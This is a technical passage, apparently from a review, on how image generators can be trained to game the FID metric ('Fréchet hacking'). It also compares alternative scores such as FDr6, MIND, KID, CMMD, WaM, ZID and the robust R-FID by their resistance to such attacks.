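Here M is the average of each feature vector times its own transpose. Yang and colleagues set β to 0.999, so a new batch counts for 0.1% of the total.

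Software works out the gradient automatically, but writing it down shows what the generator learns from. For an image with features fᵢ in a batch of B, and before the division in step 5, the gradient is

(2(1 − β)/B)(fᵢ − tᵢ), with tᵢ = μ_r + T(fᵢ − μ_g)

where T is the matrix that stretches the generated covariance into the reference covariance. (This is a derivation from the FID formula, and Yang and colleagues don't state it.) With one feature, T is σ_r/σ_g. In the earlier example with generated values 3 and 5 and reference values 2 and 8, the targets are 2 and 8.

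Each image therefore has its own target in feature space, as in the pixel attacks. The target depends only on the image's current features and the two sets of means and covariances, so it moves as the generator changes. A beak is no better than a patch of noise if both move the features equally far towards the target.

Storing statistics made the loss effective. After 50 passes of about 1,250 steps each, the FID of pMF-B was 1.05 with a queue of 5,000 images, 0.89 with 50,000 and 1.22 with 500,000. The running average gave the lowest FID, 0.81. Yang and colleagues attribute the worse result at 500,000 to stale features, which come from earlier versions of the generator. In *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) object to stored statistics for this reason and instead generate a fresh batch of 5,120 images at every step.

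Staleness cannot be the full explanation, though. A queue of 500,000 holds about 490 batches, with an average age of roughly 245 steps. The running average with β at 0.999 gave the best score, even though its contents have an average age of about 1,000 steps. The sharp cut-off at the end of a queue may also matter.

### A score from six feature networks

To check whether a lower FID meant better images, Yang and colleagues needed scores that the training had not targeted. Fréchet distances from different feature networks have very different scales, so they divide each one by the distance for real validation images. For a feature network φ, generated images G, ImageNet training images T and validation images V, the ratio is

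FDr_φ(G) = FD_φ(G, T) / FD_φ(V, T)

FDr6 is the plain average over six networks:

FDr6(G) = (FDr_φ₁(G) + … + FDr_φ₆(G)) / 6

The validation images score exactly 1. A ratio of 2 means the generated images' squared distance from the training set, measured with that network, is twice that of the validation images.

The six networks are Inception-v3; ConvNeXt-v2, a newer convolutional network tuned on ImageNet classes; DINOv2, trained without labels; MAE, trained to fill in hidden parts of a picture; CLIP; and SigLIP2, which learned from captioned images as CLIP did. Their ratios for two generators, before and after training on Inception features alone, were:

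| Generator | Inception | ConvNeXt | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP2 | CLIP | FDr6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pMF-B, original | 1.98 | 1.93 | 10.13 | 13.81 | 31.03 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| pMF-B, trained on FID | 0.48 | 1.26 | 7.52 | 8.51 | 26.02 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| JiT-H, original with 50 steps | 1.18 | 2.52 | 4.28 | 5.65 | 11.91 | 20.40 | 7.66 |
| JiT-H, trained on FID, one step | 0.43 | 1.92 | 5.39 | 13.21 | 20.70 | 19.44 | 10.18 |

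FDr6 is a plain average of ratios, so the networks with the largest ratios influence it most. SigLIP2 and CLIP together account for 73% of the trained pMF-B's score, and Inception for less than 1%. Like FID, FDr6 compares only means and covariances. Yang and colleagues present it as more robust than FID, not as a replacement for human judgement.

### Where the images improved and where they did not

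pMF-B's gain partly carried over to the five held-out feature networks. Its FID fell by 76%, from 3.31 to 0.81, while its ratios in those networks fell by between 10% and 38%. FDr6 fell from 13.70 to 10.81, and only about a twelfth of that drop came from Inception. Yang and colleagues also judged the new images better by eye.

The method could produce better images, however. When Yang and colleagues trained the same generator on SigLIP2 features instead, FID rose to 7.71, but FDr6 fell to 5.85 and objects had better structure. *FeaTok* (2026), a paper on another image-generation method, cites the drop in FID from 3.31 to 0.81 as a case of optimising FID directly "without producing the best samples". This is accurate but omits that the samples did improve on the original ones.

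The results across nine generators show a clear divide. These runs lasted 100 passes instead of 50, so the pMF-B figures differ slightly. The last column gives FDr6 after training on SigLIP2, Inception and MAE together, a combination Yang and colleagues call SIM.

| Generator | FID, original → trained on Inception | FDr6, original → trained on Inception | FDr6, trained on SIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| pMF-B | 3.31 → 0.77 | 13.70 → 10.66 | 3.50 |
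| pMF-L | 2.72 → 0.73 | 9.09 → 6.19 | 2.09 |
| pMF-H | 2.29 → 0.72 | 6.87 → 4.86 | 1.89 |
| iMF-B | 3.45 → 0.79 | 15.29 → 11.34 | 5.56 |
| iMF-L | 1.93 → 0.75 | 9.06 → 6.63 | 2.74 |
| iMF-XL | 1.82 → 0.72 | 8.39 → 6.01 | 2.45 |
| JiT-B | 3.71 → 0.76 | 15.65 → 22.48 | 5.53 |
| JiT-L | 2.59 → 0.73 | 10.73 → 12.75 | 3.24 |
| JiT-H | 1.97 → 0.72 | 7.66 → 10.18 | 2.65 |

The pMF and iMF generators were built to work in one step, and training on Inception improved both of their scores. JiT normally removes noise over 50 steps, but Yang and colleagues made it produce an image in one step and relied on the Fréchet loss to repair the result. The one-step JiT-B has a far better FID than the 50-step original (0.76 against 3.71) but a much worse FDr6 (22.48 against 15.65).

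The comparison with the 50-step original is demanding. Before the repair, JiT-L used in one step had an FID of 292 and an FDr6 of 215, so training on Inception features turned near-noise into recognisable pictures. It didn't restore the quality of the 50-step images, even though the repaired model's FID was better than the original's. The damage was also uneven. For JiT-H, the MAE ratio more than doubled and the SigLIP2 ratio rose by 74%, while the ConvNeXt and CLIP ratios fell slightly.

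All nine FID scores after training lie between 0.72 and 0.79, while the FDr6 scores range from 4.86 to 22.48. The FID scores have probably hit a floor set by sampling error. Vashist and colleagues got 0.85 for 50,000 real photographs drawn at random from the ImageNet training set, though their software may differ in details. A generator can score slightly lower because the evaluation takes exactly 50 images from each class, which removes one source of chance variation. At this level, FID can no longer be used to determine whether a generator has improved or got worse.

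Yue, McLeish and colleagues (2026) also got mixed results in *Sphere Encoder 2*, where they added a Fréchet term to the training of a generator that turns random points on a high-dimensional sphere into images. The term used features from Inception and two other small networks, and the training kept several other losses. In one-step generation, the smaller model's FID fell from 5.20 to 3.43 and its FDr6 from 14.53 to 12.76. The larger model's one-step FID fell from 8.59 to 5.14, but its FDr6 rose from 11.96 to 13.97.

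In Yue and colleagues' breakdown for the smaller one-step model, Inception contributed only 11% of the drop in FDr6, and the other five ratios each fell by about 10 to 13%. This doesn't fit their description of the gains in FDr6, which they attribute almost entirely to its Inception part, writing that the other five networks "do not move much".

### What people preferred

Yang and colleagues also asked 17 people to compare images, and collected 2,929 valid votes. For each vote, a participant saw two grids of nine images from the same ImageNet class and chose the one with higher visual fidelity or declared a tie. In some votes, the grids came from a fine-tuned generator and its original version, given the same random inputs. In others, one grid came from a generator and the other contained real validation photographs.

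Participants preferred the fine-tuned version in all three families. They still preferred real photographs to images from the best generator, a fine-tuned pMF-H, even though its FID of 0.77 is less than half the photographs' 1.68.

Every fine-tuned generator in the study had trained on the three SIM networks, though, and none on Inception alone, which is the more doubtful case. The votes therefore don't show whether minimising FID itself produces images that people prefer. For pMF-H, training on the SIM networks and training on Inception alone gave almost the same FID (0.77 and 0.72) but very different FDr6 scores (1.89 and 4.86).

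Even the positive result is limited, because participants judged fidelity but not variety. Yang and colleagues also ran every generator at the settings that gave it the best FID, and the originals may look better at other settings.

### Fréchet hacking

*AdvFD* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives two demonstrations of "Fréchet hacking", its term for training in which the targeted distance keeps falling while the images, or the distances in other feature networks, stop improving or get worse.

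In the first, they froze pMF-B and learned a single noise pattern to add to every image it produced, with FID as the only objective. The pattern left clearly visible fine-grained artefacts in the images, yet FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56, which is 30% of the improvement that Yang and colleagues got by retraining the whole generator. Because the same pattern is added to an image of a lizard and an image of a typewriter, it cannot correct the shape of either object. It probably works mainly by shifting the average features.

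This is the clearest case in which FID improves because the images get worse. A viewer would see the harm immediately, unlike in the DeepMind pixel attack or the selection attack.

The second demonstration follows JiT-B during training on Inception features. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, its Inception ratio fell by 29.4% while its CLIP ratio rose by 8.5%. This is consistent with the poor final FDr6 that Yang and colleagues measured for the same generator and objective. However, the comparison covers only part of one run and uses only CLIP, one of five possible checks.

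Another result from Gao and colleagues is weaker evidence of hacking than it may seem. When they extended the training of JiT-B on the three SIM networks, FDr6 worsened from 5.53 to 7.70, but FID also worsened, from 1.00 to 1.71, even though Inception was one of the targets. A run that gets worse on its own target has become unstable or gone stale, which is a different problem from gaming. They use the comparison to support their remedy, a feature network that keeps training alongside the generator.

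Yang and colleagues had already hacked the metrics on purpose by training pMF-B on Inception-based scores at 100 times their usual learning rate. Its FID improved from 3.31 to 2.09, and its Inception Score, for which higher is nominally better, reached 660, compared with 232 for real validation images. But its pictures had unnatural colours and obvious artefacts, and its FDr6 was 50.66. They report repeatedly seeing similar variants in early experiments, some with an FID as low as 0.9. The queue of 500,000 images caused a milder, unintended case, in which FID improved to 1.22 but FDr6 rose from 13.70 to 17.67.

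A score below that of real images does not prove hacking. Feng and colleagues note that the SIM-trained pMF-H scores better than validation photographs on Inception, ConvNeXt and MAE features, and they attribute this to gaming of individual networks. But Yang and colleagues never trained that generator on ConvNeXt, so its low ConvNeXt ratio must have come from a change that carried over from training on the other networks. That change could be a real improvement, a weakness the networks share, or both.

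### Why a generator has less freedom than free pixels

An attacker who edits 50,000 images of 256 × 256 pixels can set about 9.8 billion values separately, using Inception's gradient to compute a new invisible perturbation for each image. The generator pMF-B has 118 million weights, each of which affects every image, and it also has to work for random inputs it has never received. To hide a separate perturbation in each image, it would have to learn a general rule for computing them.

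By comparison, a generator is well suited to learning a change to its weights that adds beaks to birds in general, because it already produces beaks in other images. This may be why the BigGAN drew missing parts that a pixel attack on the same images would not have added.

The limit is loose, because FID compares only about 2.1 million numbers, and 118 million weights can match them in many ways. The single noise pattern also shows that gaming FID doesn't require a separate solution for each image. A generator could learn to add such a pattern to every image it produces, and its last layers could probably do so without altering the objects. It could also change how often things like seat belts appear, as in the selection attack, without rendering any of them better.

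How far training moves the weights therefore matters a good deal. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned pMF with a learning rate that they raised to 0.000001 over the first few passes and then gradually lowered. Their optimiser changes each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step, so even a weight that moved in the same direction throughout the 62,500 steps of the shorter runs would shift by only about 0.03. The generator stays close to the original, which already drew reasonable pictures, and keeps most of what it learned about details that Inception ignores. At 100 times the learning rate it can lose those details, as the artefacts in the deliberate test showed.

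JiT's one-step images started out close to noise, much worse than pMF's, and its learning rate was ten times higher, so the Fréchet loss had to supply nearly all of the image quality. Inception features alone left out much of what the other networks detect. Adding SigLIP2 and MAE lowered JiT-B's FDr6 from 22.48 to 5.53, and JiT-H's CLIP ratio fell from 19.44 to 10.37 even though no run targeted it.

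Like a good starting point, an additional loss can help keep a generator from producing artefacts. SNGAN produced artefacts only after its discriminator was removed. Glow produced them even with its likelihood loss, so a second loss helps only if it penalises the faults that FID misses.

Readers of a published FID need to know whether the generator was trained on it. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj asked researchers to mark every generator trained on FID, for example by adding "FID" to its name. pMF-B, which was trained on FID, has a better FID than BAR-L, which was not (0.77 against 1.01), but a worse FDr6 score (10.66 against 3.57).

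## Metrics that compare more than the mean and covariance

One defence against the attacks on FID is to keep Inception's features and replace the formula. Several researchers have proposed scores that compare more than the mean and covariance. Some of these are proper metrics, so no construction like Chen's can bring them to zero with the wrong distribution. In practice, that guarantee matters less than how strongly a score computed from a sample of realistic size responds to differences beyond the first two moments.

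### Projecting and sorting

The most direct replacement would be the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of features, which measures the least movement needed to turn one set into the other. In 2,048 dimensions this is slow to compute, and more images barely improve the estimate. Its error can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/2048), where n is the number of images, and at that rate going from one image to 50,000 would reduce it by about half a per cent. Both problems disappear with a single feature. Matching the smallest value to the smallest, the second smallest to the second smallest and so on gives the least movement, so a computer only has to sort the values.

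MIND, the score that Berthet and colleagues propose, uses this shortcut many times over:

1. Draw a random direction in feature space, a vector u of length one.
2. Project every feature vector f onto it by computing u·f, which leaves one number per image.
3. Sort the numbers for the real images and, separately, those for the generated images.
4. Pair the two lists in order and average the squared differences.
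5. Repeat for many directions (1,000 in the attack experiment), average the results and multiply by 3d, where d is the number of features. For Inception, 3d is 6,144.

The average over all directions is the square of the sliced Wasserstein distance, which is a proper metric. A difference in means of squared length L² contributes only L²/d to this average, so multiplying by d restores the contribution to L². Berthet and colleagues chose the factor of 3 only because it gave MIND values similar to FID values late in a training run on small ImageNet images.

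### Mean, spread and shape

To see what moment matching does to MIND, consider one projection, with means μ_r and μ_g and standard deviations σ_r and σ_g. The average cost of any pairing is (μ_r − μ_g)² + σ_r² + σ_g² minus twice the covariance of the paired values. Write ρ for the correlation between the two sorted lists, so that this covariance is ρσ_rσ_g. Adding and subtracting 2σ_rσ_g then gives

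W₂² = (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)² + 2σ_rσ_g(1 − ρ)

*Basic statistics for probabilistic symbolic variables* (2011) proves this formula and calls the three terms location, size and shape. *Wasserstein Target Diagram for Model Evaluation* (2026) uses the same split to compare a model's output with observations. The correlation ρ equals 1 only when one distribution is a shifted and stretched copy of the other, so the last term measures only differences in shape.

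The location and size terms add up to the FID for a single feature. Matching the mean vectors and covariance matrices of two sets gives their projections the same mean and variance in every direction, so both terms are zero and only the shape term remains.

Suppose one projection has a standard normal distribution and the other is −1 or 1 with equal probability. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, so the FID is 0. Sorting pairs the negative half of the normal with −1 and the positive half with 1. The correlation ρ is the average absolute value of a standard normal, √(2/π) or about 0.80, so the squared distance is 2(1 − ρ), or about 0.40. The squared distance between the earlier sets, −1, −1, 1, 1 and −√2, 0, 0, √2, is about 0.59.

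### What was left after the DeepMind attack

Berthet and colleagues measured how much of each score remained after they had altered 4,096 copies of one picture.

| Score | What it compares | Share of the starting score left |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-only FID | Means | 2.6% |
| Sliced FID | Mean and spread of each random projection | 4.2% |
| FID | Means and covariances | 11.2% |
| Gaussian-kernel MMD | Whole distributions | 12.2% |
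| MIND | Whole distributions, one projection at a time | 31.1% |

MIND held up best, though it still lost more than two thirds of its value. Berthet and colleagues acknowledge that the attack affects MIND, but they attribute its robustness to its origin in a proper distance. Their table doesn't fit that explanation, because Gaussian-kernel MMD is also a proper metric and did little better than FID.

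Sliced FID is the average of the location and size terms, so MIND is 3d times sliced FID plus 3d times the average shape term. At the start, all the copies were identical and each projection was a single point, so σ_g and the shape term were zero and MIND was exactly 3d times sliced FID. Afterwards, MIND had fallen to 31.1% of its starting value, and the location and size terms had fallen to 4.2%. If both percentages use the same weights and reference images, the other 26.9 percentage points, nearly nine tenths of the remaining MIND, came from differences in shape, which FID ignores.

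Without a real-real baseline, the table doesn't show whether a MIND of 31.1% would have given the altered copies away.

### Why random projections look Gaussian

MIND's shape term is weaker in high dimensions because random projections tend to be Gaussian, whatever the distributions of the individual features. Each projection multiplies 2,048 features by small random weights and adds the results, and a sum of many small, loosely related contributions tends towards a bell curve. *Fast Approximation of the Generalized Sliced-Wasserstein Distance* (2022) describes this as a general result for high-dimensional data under mild assumptions. *Fast Approximation of the Sliced-Wasserstein Distance Using Concentration of Random Projections* (2021) uses it to compute the distance faster, with an accuracy guarantee that requires the features to be only weakly dependent. If the projections of both sets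 are Gaussian, the shape term is zero and MIND provides no more information than sliced FID.

An extreme case is Chen's coin-toss distribution with 2,048 independent features, each −1 or 1, compared with 2,048 independent standard normals. The squared 2-Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is 0.40 per feature, or about 828 in total. Yet in a typical random direction, the projected coin tosses differ from a normal only by an excess kurtosis of about −0.003. By the usual approximation for nearly normal distributions, the shape term is then about 0.00000009, which makes MIND about 0.0005. Sampling error would hide this, because with two samples of 5,000, chance differences between the means alone add about 2.5 to MIND.

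Real Inception features are not independent, and photographs of the same class form clusters, so their projections need not be close to Gaussian. For a typical starting photograph, the shape term left after the attack was about 0.54 times the average variance of a projection. The same term is only 0.40 between a standard normal variable and one that equals +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the altered copies, the real photographs or both must have been far from Gaussian.

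But this may partly reflect an imperfect attack. In a random direction, each target lies √T(u·uᵢ) above or below the mean, and the 2,048 numbers u·uᵢ are roughly Gaussian. If every copy had reached its target and counted equally, the projections would have been nearly Gaussian, with the same average variance as the real ones. MIND could then have fallen well below 31.1%, provided the real projections are also close to Gaussian. Berthet and colleagues don't show either set of projections, so this remains open.

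### KID and its cubic kernel

MMD avoids projections and compares pairs of images instead. A kernel k(x, y) is a formula for the similarity of two feature vectors. With x and x′ for two different real images and y and y′ for two generated ones,

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

If the two sets come from the same distribution, a real and a generated image are as similar on average as two real images or two generated ones, and the terms cancel. The kernel determines which pairs of different distributions, if any, also make them cancel.

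KID uses k(x, y) = (x·y/d + 1)³. Bińkowski and colleagues chose it partly because it has no settings to tune and partly to keep their score distinct from the MMD losses on which they were training generators. Multiplying out the cube shows exactly what it compares:

KID = (3/d)‖Δm₁‖² + (3/d²)‖ΔM₂‖² + (1/d³)‖ΔM₃‖²

Here Δ is the difference between the two sets, m₁ is the mean, and M₂ and M₃ are the tables of average products of two and of three features. The formula contains no other moments, so KID is zero for the sets −1, −1, 1, 1 and −√2, 0, 0, √2, which are symmetric and whose moments first differ at the fourth. For the same reason, *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026), a benchmark for predicted microscope images, warns that a low KID doesn't prove that predictions cover the full range of real images.

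KID's practical advantage over FID is that its usual estimate is unbiased. When Bińkowski and colleagues compared two samples of 2,000 real CIFAR-10 images, the KID estimate was already essentially zero.

### The Gaussian kernel in many dimensions

A Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2s²)), makes MMD a proper metric. The width s sets the distance beyond which two images no longer count as similar. For the same two sets of four values, MMD² is about 0.036 with a width of 1 but only 0.00002 with a width of 3. The wider kernel reduces MMD² by a factor of about 1,600 for this difference in shape, but only by a factor of about four for a small shift in the mean. MMD is a proper metric at either width, but with a few thousand images the wider kernel would be unlikely to distinguish the two sets.

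High dimensions have a similar effect. With thousands of features, the distances between most pairs of images are nearly equal, so the kernel operates over a narrow range in which a few terms of its Taylor series describe it well. The early terms depend on low moments. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension*, worked out how many moments MMD can detect when the number of features p and the total number of observations N grow together, with a kernel width comparable to the typical distance between points:

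- If N grows more slowly than p^(1/2), MMD mainly detects differences in the means and the total variance.
- If N grows more slowly than p^(3/2), it mainly detects differences in the means and covariances.
- If N grows more slowly than p^(7/2), it mainly detects differences in the first four moments.

For p = 2,048, these powers are about 45, 93,000 and 390 billion. The 4,096 altered copies and 50,000 reference images would total about 54,000, which is in the range where MMD mostly compares means and covariances. This is a likely reason Gaussian-kernel MMD fell almost as far as FID in the DeepMind attack. The explanation is uncertain because the theorem describes growth rates rather than exact thresholds and assumes that the variance isn't concentrated in a few directions. Berthet and colleagues also don't report their kernel width.

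Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues proposed CMMD in *Rethinking FID* (2024). It applies a Gaussian kernel of width 10 to CLIP features. In a two-dimensional test, they compared a round Gaussian with a mixture of four Gaussians that were initially identical to it, then moved the four apart while holding the mixture's mean and covariance fixed. The Fréchet distance and Chong and Forsyth's corrected version of it both stayed at 0.0 through all seven stages, while MMD (multiplied by 1,000) rose from 0 to 244.9. This shows that MMD can detect such differences in two dimensions, but Yan and Zhang's problem hardly arises there.

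Jayasumana and colleagues also compared the text-to-image model Muse with a version they stopped early to make its images worse. Three raters judged each pair of images from 1,633 prompts.

| | Full model | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by most raters | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| FID | 21.40 | 18.42 |
| KID | 0.0105 | 0.0080 |
| CMMD | 0.721 | 0.951 |

FID and KID both gave the worse model the better score, and only CMMD matched the raters' preference. KID is also an MMD, so replacing the Fréchet formula with an MMD was evidently not enough. The improvement may come from the CLIP features, the Gaussian kernel or both. A Fréchet distance on CLIP features would have helped to separate their effects, but Jayasumana and colleagues don't report one for this test. They also didn't try to game CMMD.

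### Fitting several Gaussians instead of one

Luzi, Ortiz Marrero and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating generative networks using Gaussian mixtures of image features*, kept FID's basic approach but fitted a mixture of Gaussians to each set. Their score, WaM, uses 15 components for Inception and takes the logarithm of the features first. It computes the Fréchet distance between every real component and every generated one. It then finds the cheapest way to move the weight of one mixture onto the other:

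WaM² = the minimum of Σ γᵢⱼ × FD(real component i, generated component j)

where FD is the Fréchet distance in FID's squared form and γᵢⱼ is the share of weight moved from component i to component j. With a single component and no logarithm, this is FID. With more components, two sets must agree on the position, spread and weight of each cluster to score zero, so matching the overall mean and covariance is no longer enough.

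Luzi and colleagues tested WaM with invisible pixel changes of at most 0.25% of the brightness range. They chose the changes to push the feature mean or covariance away from that of the ImageNet training images. These changes raise the scores, so the test measures sensitivity to invisible noise, not resistance to moment matching.

| Images | FID | WaM² | KID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, unaltered | 3.7 | 237.0 | 0.0007 |
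| Real, mean attacked | 46.6 | 280.0 | 0.066 |
| Real, covariance attacked | 113.0 | 422.5 | 0.087 |
| BigGAN, unaltered | 55.7 | 378.4 | 0.029 |
| BigGAN, mean attacked | 154.2 | 424.3 | 0.139 |
| BigGAN, covariance attacked | 125.7 | 540.8 | 0.014 |

For real photographs, the attack on the mean multiplied FID by 12.7 and WaM² by only 1.18. Luzi and colleagues conclude that WaM is far more robust, but these ratios exaggerate the difference. Unaltered photographs score 237 on WaM² and only 3.7 on FID, so the same absolute increase produces a much smaller ratio on WaM². Comparing the altered photographs with BigGAN's images is fairer. The photographs still score better on both metrics after the attack on the mean, but on neither after the attack on the covariance.

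The high baseline probably comes partly from sampling error. Fifteen full covariance matrices have about 31 million distinct entries, and 50,000 images provide an average of only 3,300 per component.

The last row of the table is more worrying for KID. An attack designed to push the covariance away from the real one raised BigGAN's FID from 55.7 to 125.7 but cut its KID from 0.029 to 0.014. Invisible changes to a working generator's output halved KID, even though the attack wasn't designed to lower it. Luzi and colleagues mention that some KID ratios were smaller than WaM's but don't discuss this case.

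### ZID

ZID, the test that Chen proposes in *What FID Hides*, combines several measures of similarity so that a difference missed by one may show up in another. It uses three:

- A graph links each image to its nearest neighbours in feature space and gives closer neighbours more weight.
- A Gaussian kernel has a width equal to the median distance between images.
- A second Gaussian kernel has 0.175 times that width and responds mainly to unusually close pairs.

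For each measure, ZID adds up the similarity among the real images and, separately, among the generated ones, then takes a weighted sum and the difference of the two totals. With a Gaussian kernel, the weighted sum is MMD in another form. The difference is new, and it helps when the generated images vary too little. In that case, the generated images are more similar to one another than the pooled average, and the real images are less similar. These two effects largely cancel in the sum but add up in the difference. In simulations with 2,048 Gaussian features and 100 observations per set, using both quantities with the median-width kernel detected a 1% shrinkage in 98% of trials. KID, which uses only the sum, detected even much larger shrinkages in fewer than 20% of trials.

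This gives six numbers. ZID puts each on a common scale, using the values expected if the labels "real" and "generated" were random, and converts it to a tail probability. With the six probabilities sorted as r₁ ≤ … ≤ r₆, the score is

ZID = −log of the smallest of 6r₁/1, 6r₂/2, …, 6r₆/6

where any value above 1 counts as 1. A single extreme number is enough for a high score. To get a p-value, Chen shuffles the labels, typically 499 times, and counts how often the shuffled data score at least as high.

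Chen's noise images scored 17.2, higher than any of the 499 shuffles, while held-out photographs scored 0.86. Chen cautions that the shuffle test does not give an ordinary p-value here, because the noise images were fitted to the same reference sample used for scoring. Judging by the two kernels, the noise images' features were more similar to one another at typical distances than the photographs' were, but had fewer very close pairs. ZID separated the bimodal feature vectors even more clearly, with a median score of 84.3 compared with 0.32 for real features.

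The narrow kernel is most useful for finding near-copies. In Chen's near-copy test, its rank correlation with the share of near-copies in the sample was between 0.84 and 0.98. The median-width kernel's was between −0.10 and 0.05, no better than FID's. Both kernels are proper, so the difference in this test came from their widths.

### How ZID compares with FID, KID and MIND

Chen compared the scores by their power, the percentage of trials in which a test detects a real difference when its false-alarm rate is 5%. Each trial used 200 real feature vectors and 200 altered ones, reduced to 128 dimensions. In each cell, the first figure is for CIFAR-10 and the second is for Tiny-ImageNet.

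| Change to the features | ZID | FID | KID | MIND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All variation shrunk by 5% | 97 / 89 | 8 / 8 | 6 / 5 | 18 / 18 |
| Random noise added | 68 / 62 | 7 / 7 | 7 / 5 | 5 / 8 |
| Mean shifted | 91 / 94 | 67 / 54 | 97 / 93 | 93 / 88 |
| Classes left out | 85 / 80 | 93 / 94 | 88 / 82 | 83 / 65 |

FID detected missing classes, a common fault in real generators, better than any other method tested. KID and MIND were about as good as ZID at detecting a shifted mean. ZID was better at detecting changes in spread, for which the detection rates of FID, KID and MIND were rarely much higher than their false-alarm rates.

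In a wider comparison of eight kinds of change, ZID's power was at least 70% for all eight, while each of the twelve outside methods fell to 8% or less on at least one. Chen also checked whether the scores rise with the severity of a change. The average rank correlation was 0.83 for ZID, 0.53 for MIND, 0.38 for KID and 0.27 for FID. MIND's lowest correlation was −0.01, so its scores didn't track severity for at least one kind of change.

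Chen designed both ZID and these tests, which is a reason for caution. The chosen changes favour a method built to detect many kinds of difference, though Chen set the strength of the changes by looking at all the methods together. The sample size also puts MIND at a disadvantage, since 200 images is far below the 5,000 that Berthet and colleagues recommend.

ZID changed the ranking less often on actual generators. Chen gradually tightened StyleGAN2-ADA's truncation, a sampling setting that trades variety for fidelity, and FID, KID, Gaussian-kernel MMD and ZID all rose. When the image generator DiT-XL/2 was tested at four guidance strengths, FID, KID and ZID were all best at the same strength. The scores disagreed for BigGAN, where FID improved slightly under mild truncation while KID and ZID got worse.

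### Cost and sample size

The alternatives are often faster to compute than FID. For n images and d features, the work for FID grows as nd² + d³, mainly because it requires covariances and a matrix square root. The work for MMD grows as n²d, which is worse for very large samples, but it consists of simple multiplications that a processor can do in parallel. On 30,000 images with 2,048 features, Jayasumana and colleagues measured 7.0 seconds for the Fréchet distance and 0.07 seconds for MMD. Bińkowski and colleagues limit the computation for KID by averaging over small subsets, using 100 subsets of 1,000 images in their experiments.

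MIND needs only projections and sorting. Berthet and colleagues found that at 5,000 images it was over 100 times faster than FID and used less than a tenth of the memory. WaM is slower than FID, taking about 160 seconds with 20 components compared with 20 seconds for FID, and it still uses 50,000 images. ZID has to recompute its six numbers for every shuffle, and Chen doesn't report running times.

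Generating fewer images usually saves more time than using a faster formula. MIND could separate generated pictures from real ones with 5,000 of each, while FID needed more than 10,000. Jayasumana and colleagues found that FID needed more than 20,000 images to give a stable score, while CMMD needed far fewer. MIND still needs a baseline score from comparing two samples of real photographs, which is always above zero because their sorted lists are never identical.

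MIND's efficiency doesn't seem to come from comparing whole distributions. When Berthet and colleagues tested how well different scores ranked five stages of a training run, MIND, MMD and sliced FID did about equally well. Sliced FID uses only the mean and spread of each projection, so comparing the projections' full shape apparently added little in ordinary use.

### Attacks aimed at the new scores

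The DeepMind attack was designed to match moments, not to lower MIND, and it left MIND at 31.1%. An attacker who knows which score an evaluator will use can optimise that score instead.

Training a generator directly on the metric may be easier for KID than for FID. Bińkowski and colleagues proved that, with a fixed feature network, the gradient of the usual MMD estimate is correct on average for a batch of any size. A generator trained on KID therefore wouldn't need the stored statistics that Yang and colleagues used for FID. Researchers had trained generators to minimise MMD with a fixed kernel by 2015, but Bińkowski and colleagues write that the method struggled with complex natural images.

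MIND also has a usable gradient. Sorting the projections pairs each generated image with a real one in every direction, and following the gradient moves the generated image's projection towards that of the real image. If an evaluator always used the same 1,000 directions, the attacker would only need to match those, and the 2,048-dimensional features could vary in at least 1,048 dimensions without affecting the score. Drawing new directions for each evaluation prevents this, but the attacker can also draw new directions during optimisation.

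ZID's graph is harder to attack by gradient descent because a small change to a feature vector usually leaves the order of its neighbours unchanged, and when the order does change, it changes abruptly. ZID's two kernels are smooth, so they lack this protection. Neither Berthet and colleagues nor Chen reports an attack on their own score, so the published results show how MIND and ZID respond to attacks on FID but don't measure how hard either score is to game.

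Copying the features of real photographs would defeat WaM and ZID too, as it does every score computed from the features alone.

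## Changing the feature network and the evaluation procedure

No formula can detect copied features, so the remaining defences change either the network that computes the features or the rules for submitting and scoring images.

### A feature network trained to resist small changes

Alfarra and colleagues kept FID's formula but replaced Inception with a version that they trained to resist small pixel changes. They call the resulting score R-FID. Ordinary training adjusts a classifier's weights θ to lower its loss L on labelled images. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst nearby version of each image:

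minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ κ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here x is an image, y its label and δ a change to its pixels. κ limits the length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Finding the exact maximum would take too long, so each training step approximates it with two steps of projected gradient descent from a random start. The network then learns to classify the altered image correctly. The team trained Inception from scratch this way for 90 passes through ImageNet, once with κ at 64 and once at 128.

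They then repeated their attack that raises the score of real ImageNet photographs:

| Limit on the change to each pixel value | FID | R-FID, κ = 64 | R-FID, κ = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7,929 | 21.0 | 4.5 |
| 0.02 | not reported | 293.8 | 92.1 |
| 0.03 | not reported | 657.9 | 264.6 |

The fall from 7,929 to 4.5 is hard to interpret alone because the two networks' features may have different scales, so it helps to compare the attack with ordinary blur. With κ at 128, mildly blurred photographs score 15.5 against the originals, and the most heavily blurred ones tested score 89.1. An attack limited to 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness levels, therefore scores lower than a mild blur. At 0.02, or about five levels, it scores slightly higher than the heaviest blur. Sabour and colleagues found the distortion negligible even at ten levels, so R-FID still responds strongly to some changes that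 people would hardly notice.

R-FID also did well against noise images. When Alfarra and colleagues optimised noise to copy the robust features of ImageNet photographs, the resulting images had an R-FID of 340, worse than the 198 for photographs with the heaviest random noise tested. A longer attack might score better, but its images might no longer look like noise. According to earlier work that they cite, robust features are easier to turn back into recognisable pictures. If that holds here, an image can copy a photograph's features only by coming to resemble the photograph.

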